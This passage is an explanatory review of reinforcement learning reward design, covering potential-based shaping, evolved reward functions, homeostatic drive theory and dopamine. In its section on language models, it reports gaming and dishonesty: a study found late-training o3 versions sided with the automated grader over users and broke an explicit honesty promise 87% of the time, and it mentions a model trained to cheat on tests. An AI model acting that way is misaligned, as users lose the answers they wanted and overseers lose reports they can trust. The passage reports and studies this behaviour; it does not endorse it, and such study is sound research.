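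Given the same experiences, the two learners correct their Q-values by the same amount at every step. In the example, the learner without bonuses starts with Q-values of 1 at B and 0 at A, so its first step from A to B produces a prediction error of 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95, which equals the other learner's bonus. The learners' Q-values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Nearly all the usual methods choose actions by comparing their Q-values, so both learners behave the same way.

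A hint of this kind is therefore a first guess about value, which experience then corrects. This fits Sutton and Barto's textbook advice against using the reward signal to teach an agent how to reach its goal. A bad potential also has the same drawbacks as a bad first guess. Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

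Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. If Φ is the true value function, the agent's reward plus bonus is r + γV(s′) − V(s), the formula for the prediction error. The best action in each state is then worth zero, and every other action is worth less. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that learning speed depends on the initial Q-values. If they start at zero, an untried action looks as good as the best one, so the agent keeps trying alternatives. If they start slightly below zero, a good action looks better than the untried ones as soon as the agent tries it.

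### Means mistaken for ends

A potential rewards an agent for a gain in value. Rewarding the agent for being in a valuable state is much riskier, because the agent can then collect more reward by staying there. Designers can make this mistake without noticing when they learn a reward function from people's choices.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and choose them for her health. In the second case, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but a standard method of learning rewards would learn a reward for the vegetables themselves. Such methods assume that people compare two sequences of events only by the rewards within them, but people also consider what is likely to follow. Marklund and colleagues prove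 that if people compare single steps and take later rewards into account, then with enough data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

They use an environment with three states to show how much harm this can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can try to reach a middle state with a reward of -1, and then a goal with a reward of M, which sends it back to the common state. Suppose M is 100 and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or 0.97 per step.

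Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the middle state 5 instead of −1, because people value getting there. Under the learned reward, going on to the goal earns (5 + 100)/102 = 1.03 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

The error is this harmful because the goal is hard to revisit while the middle state is easy to stay in. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for this small environment, but they cite an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent with a learned reward had to use a ladder on its way to a key. It stopped at the top rung and stayed there because it kept receiving reward for being close to success.

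The image judges in the previous section were also judging value when they picked the image closer to the goal. Agents trained on their choices still completed the six simpler tasks every time, so the confusion is not always serious.

### Language models that follow the grader

In each of these cases, the agent did what its reward function rewarded. Language models can also learn about the grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what the developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards, so the reward can't be used to distinguish them during training.

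In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the grader's preferences or users' preferences by changing what the models believed those preferences were. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If both copies wrote code in the style the grader supposedly preferred, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of users'. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

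They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The models' choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and developers.

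Another test required the model to break an explicit promise of honesty in order to complete a task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version therefore tended to be honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and its developers did not want it. The 87% is close to the rate at which that version broke the promise before reading any documents, so the documents did not create the dishonesty. The early version responded far less to the same documents, so the late version's strong dependence on what it believed the grader rewarded developed during reinforcement learning.

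These results apply to a few coding tasks and to models without safety training, so they do not show how often a released model would behave this way. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had been trained to cheat on tests for reward. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

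## How evolution could produce a reward function

OpenAI's team used its knowledge of Dota 2 to choose the game's reward weights, but nobody chose the weights that make food, warmth and play rewarding to an animal. Evolution favours animals that leave descendants, yet no animal gets a reward signal each time a grandchild is born. Singh, Lewis and Barto studied this difference between evolutionary success and reward by having a computer search for reward functions, judging each one only by how well agents using it did over their whole lives. The best reward functions rewarded other things as well as success itself.

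### Two searches, one inside the other

In the framework that Singh and colleagues proposed in 2009, an outer search tries out reward functions. For each one, an agent lives a whole life and learns from that reward, which is the inner search. A separate measure, fitness, then scores the life. The 2010 version by Singh and colleagues defines the best reward function as

r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} 𝔼_{E ∼ P} 𝔼_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩} [F(h)]

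The formula is easiest to read from the right. F(h) is the fitness of a life history h, which is everything the agent observed and did. ⟨A(r), E⟩ is agent A living in environment E with reward function r, and its life history varies by chance. P gives the probability of each environment, and the two 𝔼s average over life histories and environments. R is the set of candidate reward functions, and "arg max" picks the one with the highest average fitness.

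The set of candidate reward functions, R, must include the fitness-based reward, which adds up over a life to the agent's fitness, F. If fitness were the number of children, this reward would be 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. Because R includes this reward, the winning candidate can never do worse than it on average.

The outer search finds what holds in every environment, such as that food comes in boxes, while the agent has to learn what is particular to its own environment, such as where the boxes are.

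### Why fitness makes a poor reward

An agent with unlimited time, a full view of an unchanging environment and a reliable learning method would eventually do best with the fitness-based reward. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who similarly argue that wanting only descendants works best for an agent that fully understands the world, but that an agent without full understanding is better off also valuing intermediate steps such as eating.

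Animals have short lives, and one rewarded only at births would have to produce young by accident before it could learn any of the earlier steps, just as the agent in the corridor had to reach the goal by chance. Kanagawa and Doya (2025) also point out in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* that individuals cannot learn from death, so prey need an innate fear of predators.

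The bonuses described in the previous section, which cancel out, would help only partly. They preserve the best policy, but that is of little use if the agent can never reach it. Their effect also fades as the agent gains experience, so in a changing environment it may be gone before the agent needs it.

### Boxes that pay before they hold food

The agent in the first experiment lives on a 6-by-6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners and stay there for the agent's whole life. The agent can move, open a box or eat. When it opens a box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. Any food inside escapes when the box is fully open, so the agent must eat immediately. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step. After a meal the agent is full for one step, then hungry again. The agent's fitness is the number of meals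 it eats.

The agent learned Q-values with a discount of 0.99. Its reward could depend on its hunger and the state of the boxes, but not on its location. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 such reward functions, with values between −1 and 1, and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments. In one version of the experiment, a life lasted 10,000 steps and every closed box held food. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000.

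| State | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half only | Best fitness-based reward, food in second half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full, one open and one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
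| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Adding the same number to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged here, so even −0.01 can be a reward for opening a box. With 0.05 added, the winning reward function in the third column gives 0.04 for opening a box, 0.35 or 0.55 for a meal, and nothing otherwise. The negative values do affect learning, because the agent's Q-values start near zero. Untried actions therefore look better than familiar ones, and the agent explores.

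In the first half of the long life, the fitness-based reward is −0.01 in every state. Every policy is then worth −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer opening boxes. Under the winning function, never opening a box is worth −5, and opening one every ten steps is worth about −4.6. So the agent learns where the boxes are and how to open them while they are still empty, even though it cannot foresee the food. The outer search scored reward functions over whole lives, so functions that made agents practise in the first half scored higher.

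When food appeared, agents with the winning reward ate at a nearly constant rate from the start, whereas those with the fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food. Afterwards, the fitness-based agents mostly waited beside one box for it to close, which takes ten steps on average. Agents with the winning reward ran back and forth between the two boxes, which is usually quicker. Agents with some of the losing reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

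### A forager that expects food in the wrong place

The second experiment limited what the agent could remember. A 3-by-3 grid formed three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent could see a worm only when they were on the same square. It planned using counts of what had followed each action, given what it could see at the time. The counts didn't include where it had just been, so once it had found a worm at the end of a corridor, it could keep expecting one there, even just after eating it.

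Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

r = β_F φ_F + β_c (1 − 1/c)

where φ_F is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same state. The second term depends on the agent's own history, which the internal environment has to record. The βs are the weights.

When it was rewarded only for eating, the agent got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. An agent moving at random ate 60.5. The best reward found had weights of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for neglected actions, and an agent given this reward ate 408.7 worms. With it, an action the agent has not taken for ten steps earns 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89, about six times as much as eating a worm.

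The agent's model was still as wrong as before, but the reward kept the agent moving from corridor to corridor. The agent needed to explore for its whole life, so a temporary bonus would not have been enough. Singh and colleagues still think people who write rewards by hand should follow Sutton and Barto's advice not to put such hints in the reward, but their search found rewards that include them and work.

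### Evolution without a central judge

In these experiments a program compared the scores and picked the winner, which nothing in nature does. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, instead simulated a population of agents that eat, reproduce and die. Food provides energy, while moving and staying alive use it up. Agents with little energy are more likely to die, and those with plenty are more likely to have a child. The child inherits its parent's reward weights with random changes, but it has to learn its behaviour from scratch. Its reward at each step is

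r = w_food n + 0.01 w_act |a|

where n is the number of items eaten and |a| is the force of its movements. Both weights started near zero.

After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the weight for food was almost always positive in all five runs, and mostly above 4 out of a maximum of 10. The weight for movement was slightly negative in three runs, which resembles fatigue. In the other two it was strongly positive, even though movement wastes energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this gets newborns moving before they have ever eaten, but may make experienced foragers too restless. That would favour rewards that change with age. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses evolution to set how the weights of three extra rewards change during training, while the task reward stays at full strength. One of the extra rewards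 is for any action with a visible effect.

Where food was very dense, the weights hardly evolved, because agents survived regardless of what they found rewarding. When the environment also contained poisonous food that reduced their energy, the weight for poisonous food surprisingly evolved to be positive in most runs. Agents still survived, with a larger weight for normal food.

In their later simulation, Kanagawa and Doya added predators and gave prey reward weights for seeing predators and for seeing each other. In three of five runs, most prey evolved a negative weight for seeing predators, a simple form of fear. In the other two, most evolved a positive weight for seeing predators and a strong positive weight for seeing other prey. Both types could also coexist for millions of steps, one relying on groups and the other on turning sharply away from predators.

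When the experimenters replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls, which drained 10 units of energy but did not always kill, the weight for seeing a pitfall became positive in all five runs. Food tended to collect around the pitfalls, so approaching them was dangerous but worthwhile. Predators with large mouths tended to evolve a negative reward for eating. In one run, greedy predators ate so many prey that they died out themselves.

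In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025), a simulated creature's experience directly changes the rewards its offspring inherit, which is closer to upbringing than to genetics. Each creature inherits a weight for each kind of reward and an expectation of how much of that reward a creature its age should have collected. A mother passes on a higher weight if she has collected more than expected and a lower weight if she has collected less.

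Bailey tested the method with useless coins that each initially gave a reward of 0.3. As coins became more plentiful, creatures spent so much time collecting them that they starved and had too few young. All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out, including those that kept learning. With reward updating alone, 18 of 22 populations survived, and the reward weight for coins fell to about 0.03 or 0.04. Mothers who collected unusually many coins passed on a higher weight, but they had fewer children.

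When coins instead provided energy and made reproduction more likely, their reward weight rose to the maximum of 1, even in creatures that started with almost no reward for them. But when the coins were a strong poison and their supply rose quickly, the updating was too slow and all 12 populations died.

A reward function found by search can also fail in situations the search did not include. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for reward functions for agents solving puzzles with keys and doors. The chosen function rewarded events such as the first pickup and the first opening of a door. On a puzzle not used in the search, this function helped more than the task reward alone or a novelty bonus, but agents solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs. With a reward that people had tied to the right key and door, agents solved it in all 20.

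Metoyer then retrained agents with the chosen function on a familiar puzzle, but added an action that let them collect the available reward at once without making any progress. The average success rate over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14. The search could not have selected against this weakness, because the shortcut did not exist during the search.

### Whether intrinsic reward differs in kind

Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Rewarded behaviours vary in how directly they serve fitness. Sex is more closely tied to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it. In their experiments, the same search produced rewards for eating and for opening boxes, which supports the idea that the two kinds of reward have a common origin.

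Directness does not explain one result in their own 2009 paper. In its other experiment, food was in one corner and water in another, only eating counted toward fitness, and a thirsty agent could not eat. Among 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best fitness-based reward gave less reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being hungry but not thirsty. The best difference was 0.04, and a much larger one made agents drink so often that they ate too little.

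Singh and colleagues call the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. Neither drinking nor opening a box adds to fitness by itself, but both make eating possible. The margin in their favour is also the same in the winning functions, since an opened box was also worth 0.04 in the version with delayed food. The two labels therefore cannot be explained by how directly each act contributes to fitness. We probably call the reward for water extrinsic because thirst is a familiar bodily need, and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic because it looks like play.

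A more useful difference is what the signal depends on. The reward for opening boxes never fades, however well the agent knows them, so it isn't curiosity in the sense of a reward for learning. The forager's reward depends on its own past actions, and formulas for curiosity depend on what the agent knows or can predict. Food signals also depend on internal state, so this dependence cannot define intrinsic reward. Singh and colleagues explain that it is common in intrinsic rewards because the agent's insides stay much the same in every environment, so evolution can rely on them.

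The continuum convincingly explains where rewards come from. It is less helpful for classifying them, partly because Singh and colleagues give no way to measure how directly a reward serves fitness. Two rewards can also serve fitness equally indirectly and still produce different behaviour, if only one of them disappears once the agent has learned something.

### What people still choose

An obvious objection is that the experimenters' own choices produced the result. They measured fitness by the number of meals and let the reward depend on the state of the boxes, which made a reward for opening them possible. They also set the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would be worthwhile. For the forager, they added the term for neglected actions because they expected exploration to help. More recent searches can be larger but are open to the same objection. *Exploration Through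 Introspection* (2026) tested 312,130 reward functions in each of two environments, including some with models of normal and chronic pain, but people had chosen the components and their permitted values.

One reply is to search a much larger set of reward functions. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved small programs that calculate the reward in the food-and-water task. These programs did better than the best function from the original search. Including as many as four variables that were random numbers slowed the search only a little, so it could largely find the relevant variables without someone selecting them first.

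In *Habitats* (2026), Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama had language models write the reward programs and also dropped any fixed task. A reward survives if the agent trained on it scores higher on it than random behaviour and every other agent in the population. On new card-handling tasks, a controller trained for 10,000 episodes to choose among the resulting agents did better than agents trained from scratch for 20,000. But people still chose this test of survival, which selects for rewards that can be learned rather than for anything like staying alive.

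The simulations of birth and death have no explicit fitness function either, but Kanagawa and Doya had to choose carefully how much energy the agents used. When they doubled the energy needed for movement, all ten test populations died out. Bailey admits that the reward components in the coin experiments are "somewhat arbitrary", and the method cannot reward anything that has no component. These limits don't undermine the claim that selection for fitness can produce a reward for play, but they do mean that we need evidence from real animals to explain why those animals play.

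The other main objection is that evolution does not optimise. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, follow the economist Herbert Simon in arguing that organisms adapt well enough to get by. Some traits spread by chance, and different species live in different ways that cannot be ranked on a common scale. Singh and colleagues had already replied that their own argument needs only some reward functions to do better than others, not a search that finds the best. That is enough to explain how rewards other than fitness can evolve, but we cannot assume that whatever an animal finds rewarding helped its ancestors, as the agents with a taste for poison show.

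The formula fixes the range of environments in advance, which is a further problem for modelling predators and prey. In that simulation, each animal's environment included other animals whose rewards were also evolving, so the best weight for fear could change as the population changed. In one run, the more fearful prey overtook the more sociable ones only after eight million steps.

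## Food, water and other bodily needs

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, a piece of food was worth as much to a full agent as to a starving one. In mice, the value of water depends on thirst. *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning* describes a fast rise in dopamine when thirsty mice get water, and a much smaller one in mice that have drunk enough. So evolution seems to have supplied a rule that works out water's reward value from the state of the body, rather than a fixed value.

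### Hull's drives

In Clark Hull's drive theory, published in 1943, reward comes from reducing a drive. The body has a preferred level, or set point, for its temperature, water, sugar and so on. A departure from a set point is a need, which creates a drive. Water rewards a thirsty mouse because it reduces thirst. Berridge (2018) writes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that drive theorists typically thought of a drive as unpleasant, so they saw reward as relief and not as a pleasure in its own right.

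The theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, then lost ground as contrary experiments piled up. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived it by defining drive as a number that a reinforcement learner can use:

D(H) = (Σ |pᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the current level of one variable, such as water, and pᵢ is its set point. The sum runs over all the body's needs. If an outcome changes the body by K, its reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

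r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With only one need, the drive is the deficit raised to the power n/m. If n is 4 and m is 2, for example, the drive is the squared deficit. A meal that restores 2 units is then worth:

| Deficit before | Drive before | Deficit after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 8 | 64 | 36 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | −4 |

If the animal's deficit is 1, the meal gives no reward because it leaves the animal as far above the set point as it was below. The meal is a punishment if the animal has no deficit.

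The meal is worth more to a hungrier animal because n is larger than m. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that if both were 2, the drive would be the ordinary straight-line distance from the set point. The meal would then be worth 2 at any deficit of 2 or more. Having n larger than m also makes the agent cautious. At a deficit of 4, a guaranteed meal of 2 units is worth 12, but an even chance of 4 units or nothing is worth 8 on average.

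When the exponent m is above 1, a strong need reduces the value of anything that doesn't relieve it. With the same exponents, the meal worth 12 at a hunger of 4 is worth about 6.1 if the animal also has a thirst of 4, and about 1.2 if its thirst is 10. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

Large helpings can test the theory. At a deficit of 4, helpings of 2, 4, 6 and 8 units are worth 12, 16, 12 and 0, so the value falls once a helping exceeds the deficit. Earlier models multiplied the size of a helping by the animal's hunger, so a larger helping was always better.

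### Why maximising this reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that a policy that maximises this reward also keeps the body as close as possible to its set points over time. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later drives, adding up the discounted rewards gives

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it gets the highest return by making the discounted sum of later drives as small as possible.

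Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and two animals both start with a deficit of 4. One eats 2 units and then 2 more, for a return of 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6. The other goes without until its deficit is 6 and then eats 6 units, for a return of −20 + 0.9 × 36 = 12.4. Without discounting, both would get 16, so under the theory an animal would have no reason to avoid starving first and recovering later. The result therefore requires a discount factor below 1, which Keramati and Gutkin suggest is a reason for animals to discount the future at all.

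The homeostatic reward is close to the bonuses that cancel out over a lifetime. If an agent's potential were minus its drive, its bonus for each step would be D(H) − γD(H′), where H′ is the next state of the body. Because these bonuses cancel, they could not make eating worthwhile on their own. The homeostatic reward leaves out the γ, which adds −(1 − γ)D(H′) at every step. Rewarding relief therefore amounts to punishing the agent a little at each step for its remaining drive, plus giving it a bonus that guides it toward relief without changing which behavior is best.

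The proof also requires that all the paths it compares end at the set point, and that the animal's estimate of how food will affect its body be right on average. The theory takes the set points as given, and Hamidi and Deacon observe that it leaves the origin of these set points to evolution.

Because the sum covers the future, the theory can explain why animals act before they need anything, which Hull's theory could not. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after the same signal each day. Their temperature dropped clearly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. If drive is the squared deviation from normal temperature and we ignore the discount, warming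 up by 1 degree before a fall of 2 degrees adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the total drive, whereas waiting for the fall adds 4.

### Food in the stomach and food in the mouth

Berridge reviews experiments in which food was less rewarding when it bypassed the mouth, though it should be just as rewarding if reward is relief from a need. In some studies, rats that could press a bar to send nutrients straight into their stomachs never learned to do so. In others they learned, but got only about 30% of their normal calories this way. Hungry rats ran to a place where they could drink milk, but walked slowly to one where the milk went directly into their stomachs.

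An experiment published by David McFarland in 1969 separated reward from the relief of thirst. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and to the stomach in another. Animals that could taste the water switched to the yellow key and pecked until they were no longer thirsty. Those that received it in the stomach never switched, although the water would have relieved their thirst. Yet when animals got some water by each route, the total amount determined when they stopped.

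In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the reward depends on an estimate, K̂, of what a mouthful will do for the body, based on its taste. The reward is the predicted reduction in drive, D(H) − D(H + K̂), where H is the body's current state. The body itself changes by the true amount, K. Water that goes straight to the stomach has no taste, so K̂ and the reward are zero, but it still reduces thirst. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* used the same assumption to simulate salt appetite and reproduced findings on stomach infusion.

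Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, found a signal that could keep an animal from continuing to drink something that does it no good. They recorded dopamine neurons in mice that had gone without water overnight and then drank for five minutes. About 22% of the neurons responded in time with licking. About ten minutes after the mice began to drink, when the bottle was gone, a second wave of activity involved 39% of the neurons. Its timing matched the absorption of water into the blood. Salty water that dehydrates the body produced the first response but not the second, and water infused into the stomach produced the second without any drinking. Liquid food infused into the stomach activated 10% of the neurons during the infusion and 13% afterwards. A neuron's response to food did not correlate with its response to water.

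To test whether mice learn from the delayed signal, Grove and colleagues gave them two flavoured drinks. Each lick of one triggered an infusion of water into the stomach, and each lick of the other an infusion of salt solution. After three training sessions with each drink, the mice strongly preferred the flavour that had come with water. In another version, the mice could drink for only ten minutes, and the researchers then silenced their dopamine neurons for the rest of the hour. These mice developed no preference, although their dopamine neurons had worked normally while they drank.

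A taste can therefore be a secondary reward, like state 2 in the corridor, with rehydration as the primary one. The mice in this experiment learned from stomach infusions, even though such infusions had failed as a reward for pressing bars. *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors* notes that animals can likewise learn to lick a flavour to get nutrients in the stomach, but not to press a lever for them. The gut seems to change the value of tastes much more readily than the value of actions such as pressing a lever.

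### A cue for salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested what happens to a learned cue when the body's needs suddenly change. They trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the walls. After one lever appeared, a tube delivered a 9% salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. Sugar solution followed the second lever, and nothing followed the third. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

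After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared in this test, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. Their behaviour toward the sugar lever didn't change, and they continued to ignore the third lever. When they later tasted the salt again, their facial reactions were mostly those rats show to tastes they like. After five days with free access to salt, they partly returned to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the 9% solution again.

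A stored value cannot produce this result. Suppose each infusion contains 2 units of sodium and the drive is the squared deficit. For a rat with enough sodium, the infusion is worth −4, so after many pairings the stored value of the lever is close to −4. Only new experience can change that value, and the rat has had none when the lever first reappears after the injections, so it should still back away. Treating a lack of sodium as part of the state doesn't help, because the lever combined with a sodium shortage is then a new state, for which the rat has not learned a positive value.

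The result makes sense if the rat remembers what each lever predicts and computes the reward from its current needs. The salt lever still predicts 2 units of sodium, but if the rat now has a deficit of 4, those 2 units give a reward of 12. The sugar lever predicts no sodium, so its value does not rise.

Defining reward as a fall in drive does not by itself explain why a rat short of sodium seeks a lever associated with salt before it has tasted salt in that state. The rat must also predict the outcome. Keramati and Gutkin describe versions of their model with and without such predictions. In a version that only stores a value for each action in each bodily state, the rat would have to taste salt while short of sodium before it sought the lever.

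Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a different formula, which adds a term for the current state of the brain, log κ, to the learned value of a cue. When the rat is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, κ is 1 and the term is zero. If the learned value is −1 and κ rises to 10, the result is −1 + 2.3 = 1.3. The term has to be added because multiplying a negative value by a positive number can't make it positive. They call the resulting attraction "wanting". The formula alone doesn't explain why κ should rise for salt and not for sugar, whereas the homeostatic account explains the difference by what each contains. Keramati and Gutkin also argue that this kind of theory cannot explain why rats warmed up before receiving alcohol, because the rats' temperature was still normal when the signal came.

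But animals don't always recompute values from their current needs. Robinson and Berridge point out that in earlier experiments, rats short of sodium often had to taste salt in that state before they would repeat actions that had earned them salt. An immediate change in value seems to depend on a distinctive cue for salt, such as the lever.

### Sweeteners, overeating and curiosity

Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no calories, so by Hull's theory it should not be rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin reply that its taste leads animals to overestimate how much it will meet their needs. If animals correct such estimates through signals from the gut, as the mice did with water, saccharin should become less attractive with experience. Berridge describes rats that would work for saccharin and nutrients in the stomach together, but not for either alone. This fits the idea that the gut has to confirm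 an estimate based on taste.

Eating when full is harder to explain. For very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T that doesn't depend on need:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

With the squared deficit, adding a bonus T to the reward for a meal of size K has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). If a meal of 2 units has a bonus of 8, the set point moves up by 2 units. An animal with no deficit then gets a reward of −4 + 8 = 4 from the meal, so it eats. A second meal would give −12 + 8 = −4, so it stops after one. The bonus reproduces overeating, but only by assuming that some food is rewarding for a reason other than need.

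The bonus doesn't explain why animals overeat ordinary food, for which T is zero. Berridge cites dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein and still ate their usual amount, so they soon became obese. The theory might account for this if the brain measures hunger partly from the gut, which the infusions bypassed, but then the theory would need a definition of what each h measures.

Berridge thinks the most compelling evidence against drive theories came from experiments in the 1960s in which electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat or drink. Rats also worked to switch on the same electrodes. According to drive theories, if the stimulation increased hunger, it should have been a punishment. Keramati and Gutkin's formula has the same problem, unless the electrode produces a reward signal without changing any bodily need. More recent studies of neurons that promote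 hunger have had mixed results. In one experiment, mice avoided a flavour that had accompanied stimulation of these neurons, but in another, mice worked to turn the neurons on.

The theory does not explain why the rats explore an unfamiliar space before they eat. With m above 1, hunger should even make exploring less attractive. Keramati and Gutkin accept that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated bodily variable, and leave novelty and social rewards for future work. Yoshida and colleagues treat curiosity as a separate reward that can help an agent find food and water. So the modern version keeps Hull's account of food, water and warmth, but not his claim that all other motives derive from such needs.

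### Artificial agents with needs

Designers can give an artificial agent variables that act like hunger and thirst, and reward it for reducing the resulting drive. Yoshida and colleagues list versions that learn from camera images, control simulated bodies and run on real robots. In one simulation, agents learned to move their whole bodies without any reward for movement, because they had to reach food. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) considers a more general problem, in which an agent carries a running total and tries to bring it to a target. The method for turning that goal into step-by-step rewards gives exactly Keramati and Gutkin's formula for drive reduction.

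*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) places agents with this kind of reward in a shared environment, and in one condition each agent can also sense its partner's bodily state. The reward formula counts only the agent's own drive, so sensing that a partner is hungry does not by itself make helping rewarding. Helping would be rewarding only if the partner's hunger affected the agent's own needs or entered its reward in some other way.

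An agent also has to notice which need is urgent. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly et al., 2026) studied agents in a small grid with food and water, where running out of either was fatal. Agents whose attention followed their most urgent need survived 41% of trials, while agents that attended equally to everything survived about 20%.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether the limit on total relief protects a homeostatic reward from the kind of exploitation seen in the boat race. Its agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and they had artificial needs to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive, the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. An agent can gain at most 0.75 net reward from relieving its needs in one episode, because it loses reward whenever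 the drive rises and can at most win that reward back by relieving the drive later.

Metoyer then added an action that set all the needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action, but in only 2 with it. Solving the task would still have given them more reward. On each of 200 layouts, a successful route that used the action once or twice gave a reward of at least 1.46, while the trained agents received about 0.7 and still acted almost at random. One likely reason for the failures is that resetting the needs removed the rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which would have guided the agent toward the goal.

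In one setting, agents with needs but no reset action solved the task in all 20 runs, compared with 11 for agents given only the task reward. When the reset action was available, agents with needs solved the task in only 1 run. A penalty of 0.01 per reset raised this to 3 runs, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20, although in 7 of those runs agents still used the action at least once per episode on average.

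Metoyer tested curiosity as if it were a kind of hunger, by giving agents a need for new views. With that need alone, agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew faster. With an ordinary novelty bonus, which did not depend on any need, they solved it in 17.

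## Dopamine, pleasure and pain

When a thirsty monkey gets a drop of juice, the word "reward" can refer to the juice, the reward signal in the monkey's brain, the prediction error or the pleasure of the taste. Once the monkey has learned that juice always follows a light, the same drop probably tastes much as it did before but produces no prediction error.

Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain. Recordings from the neurons that release it fit the prediction error much better than they fit pleasure, though popular accounts call dopamine the pleasure chemical.

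### Juice, a light and a missing reward

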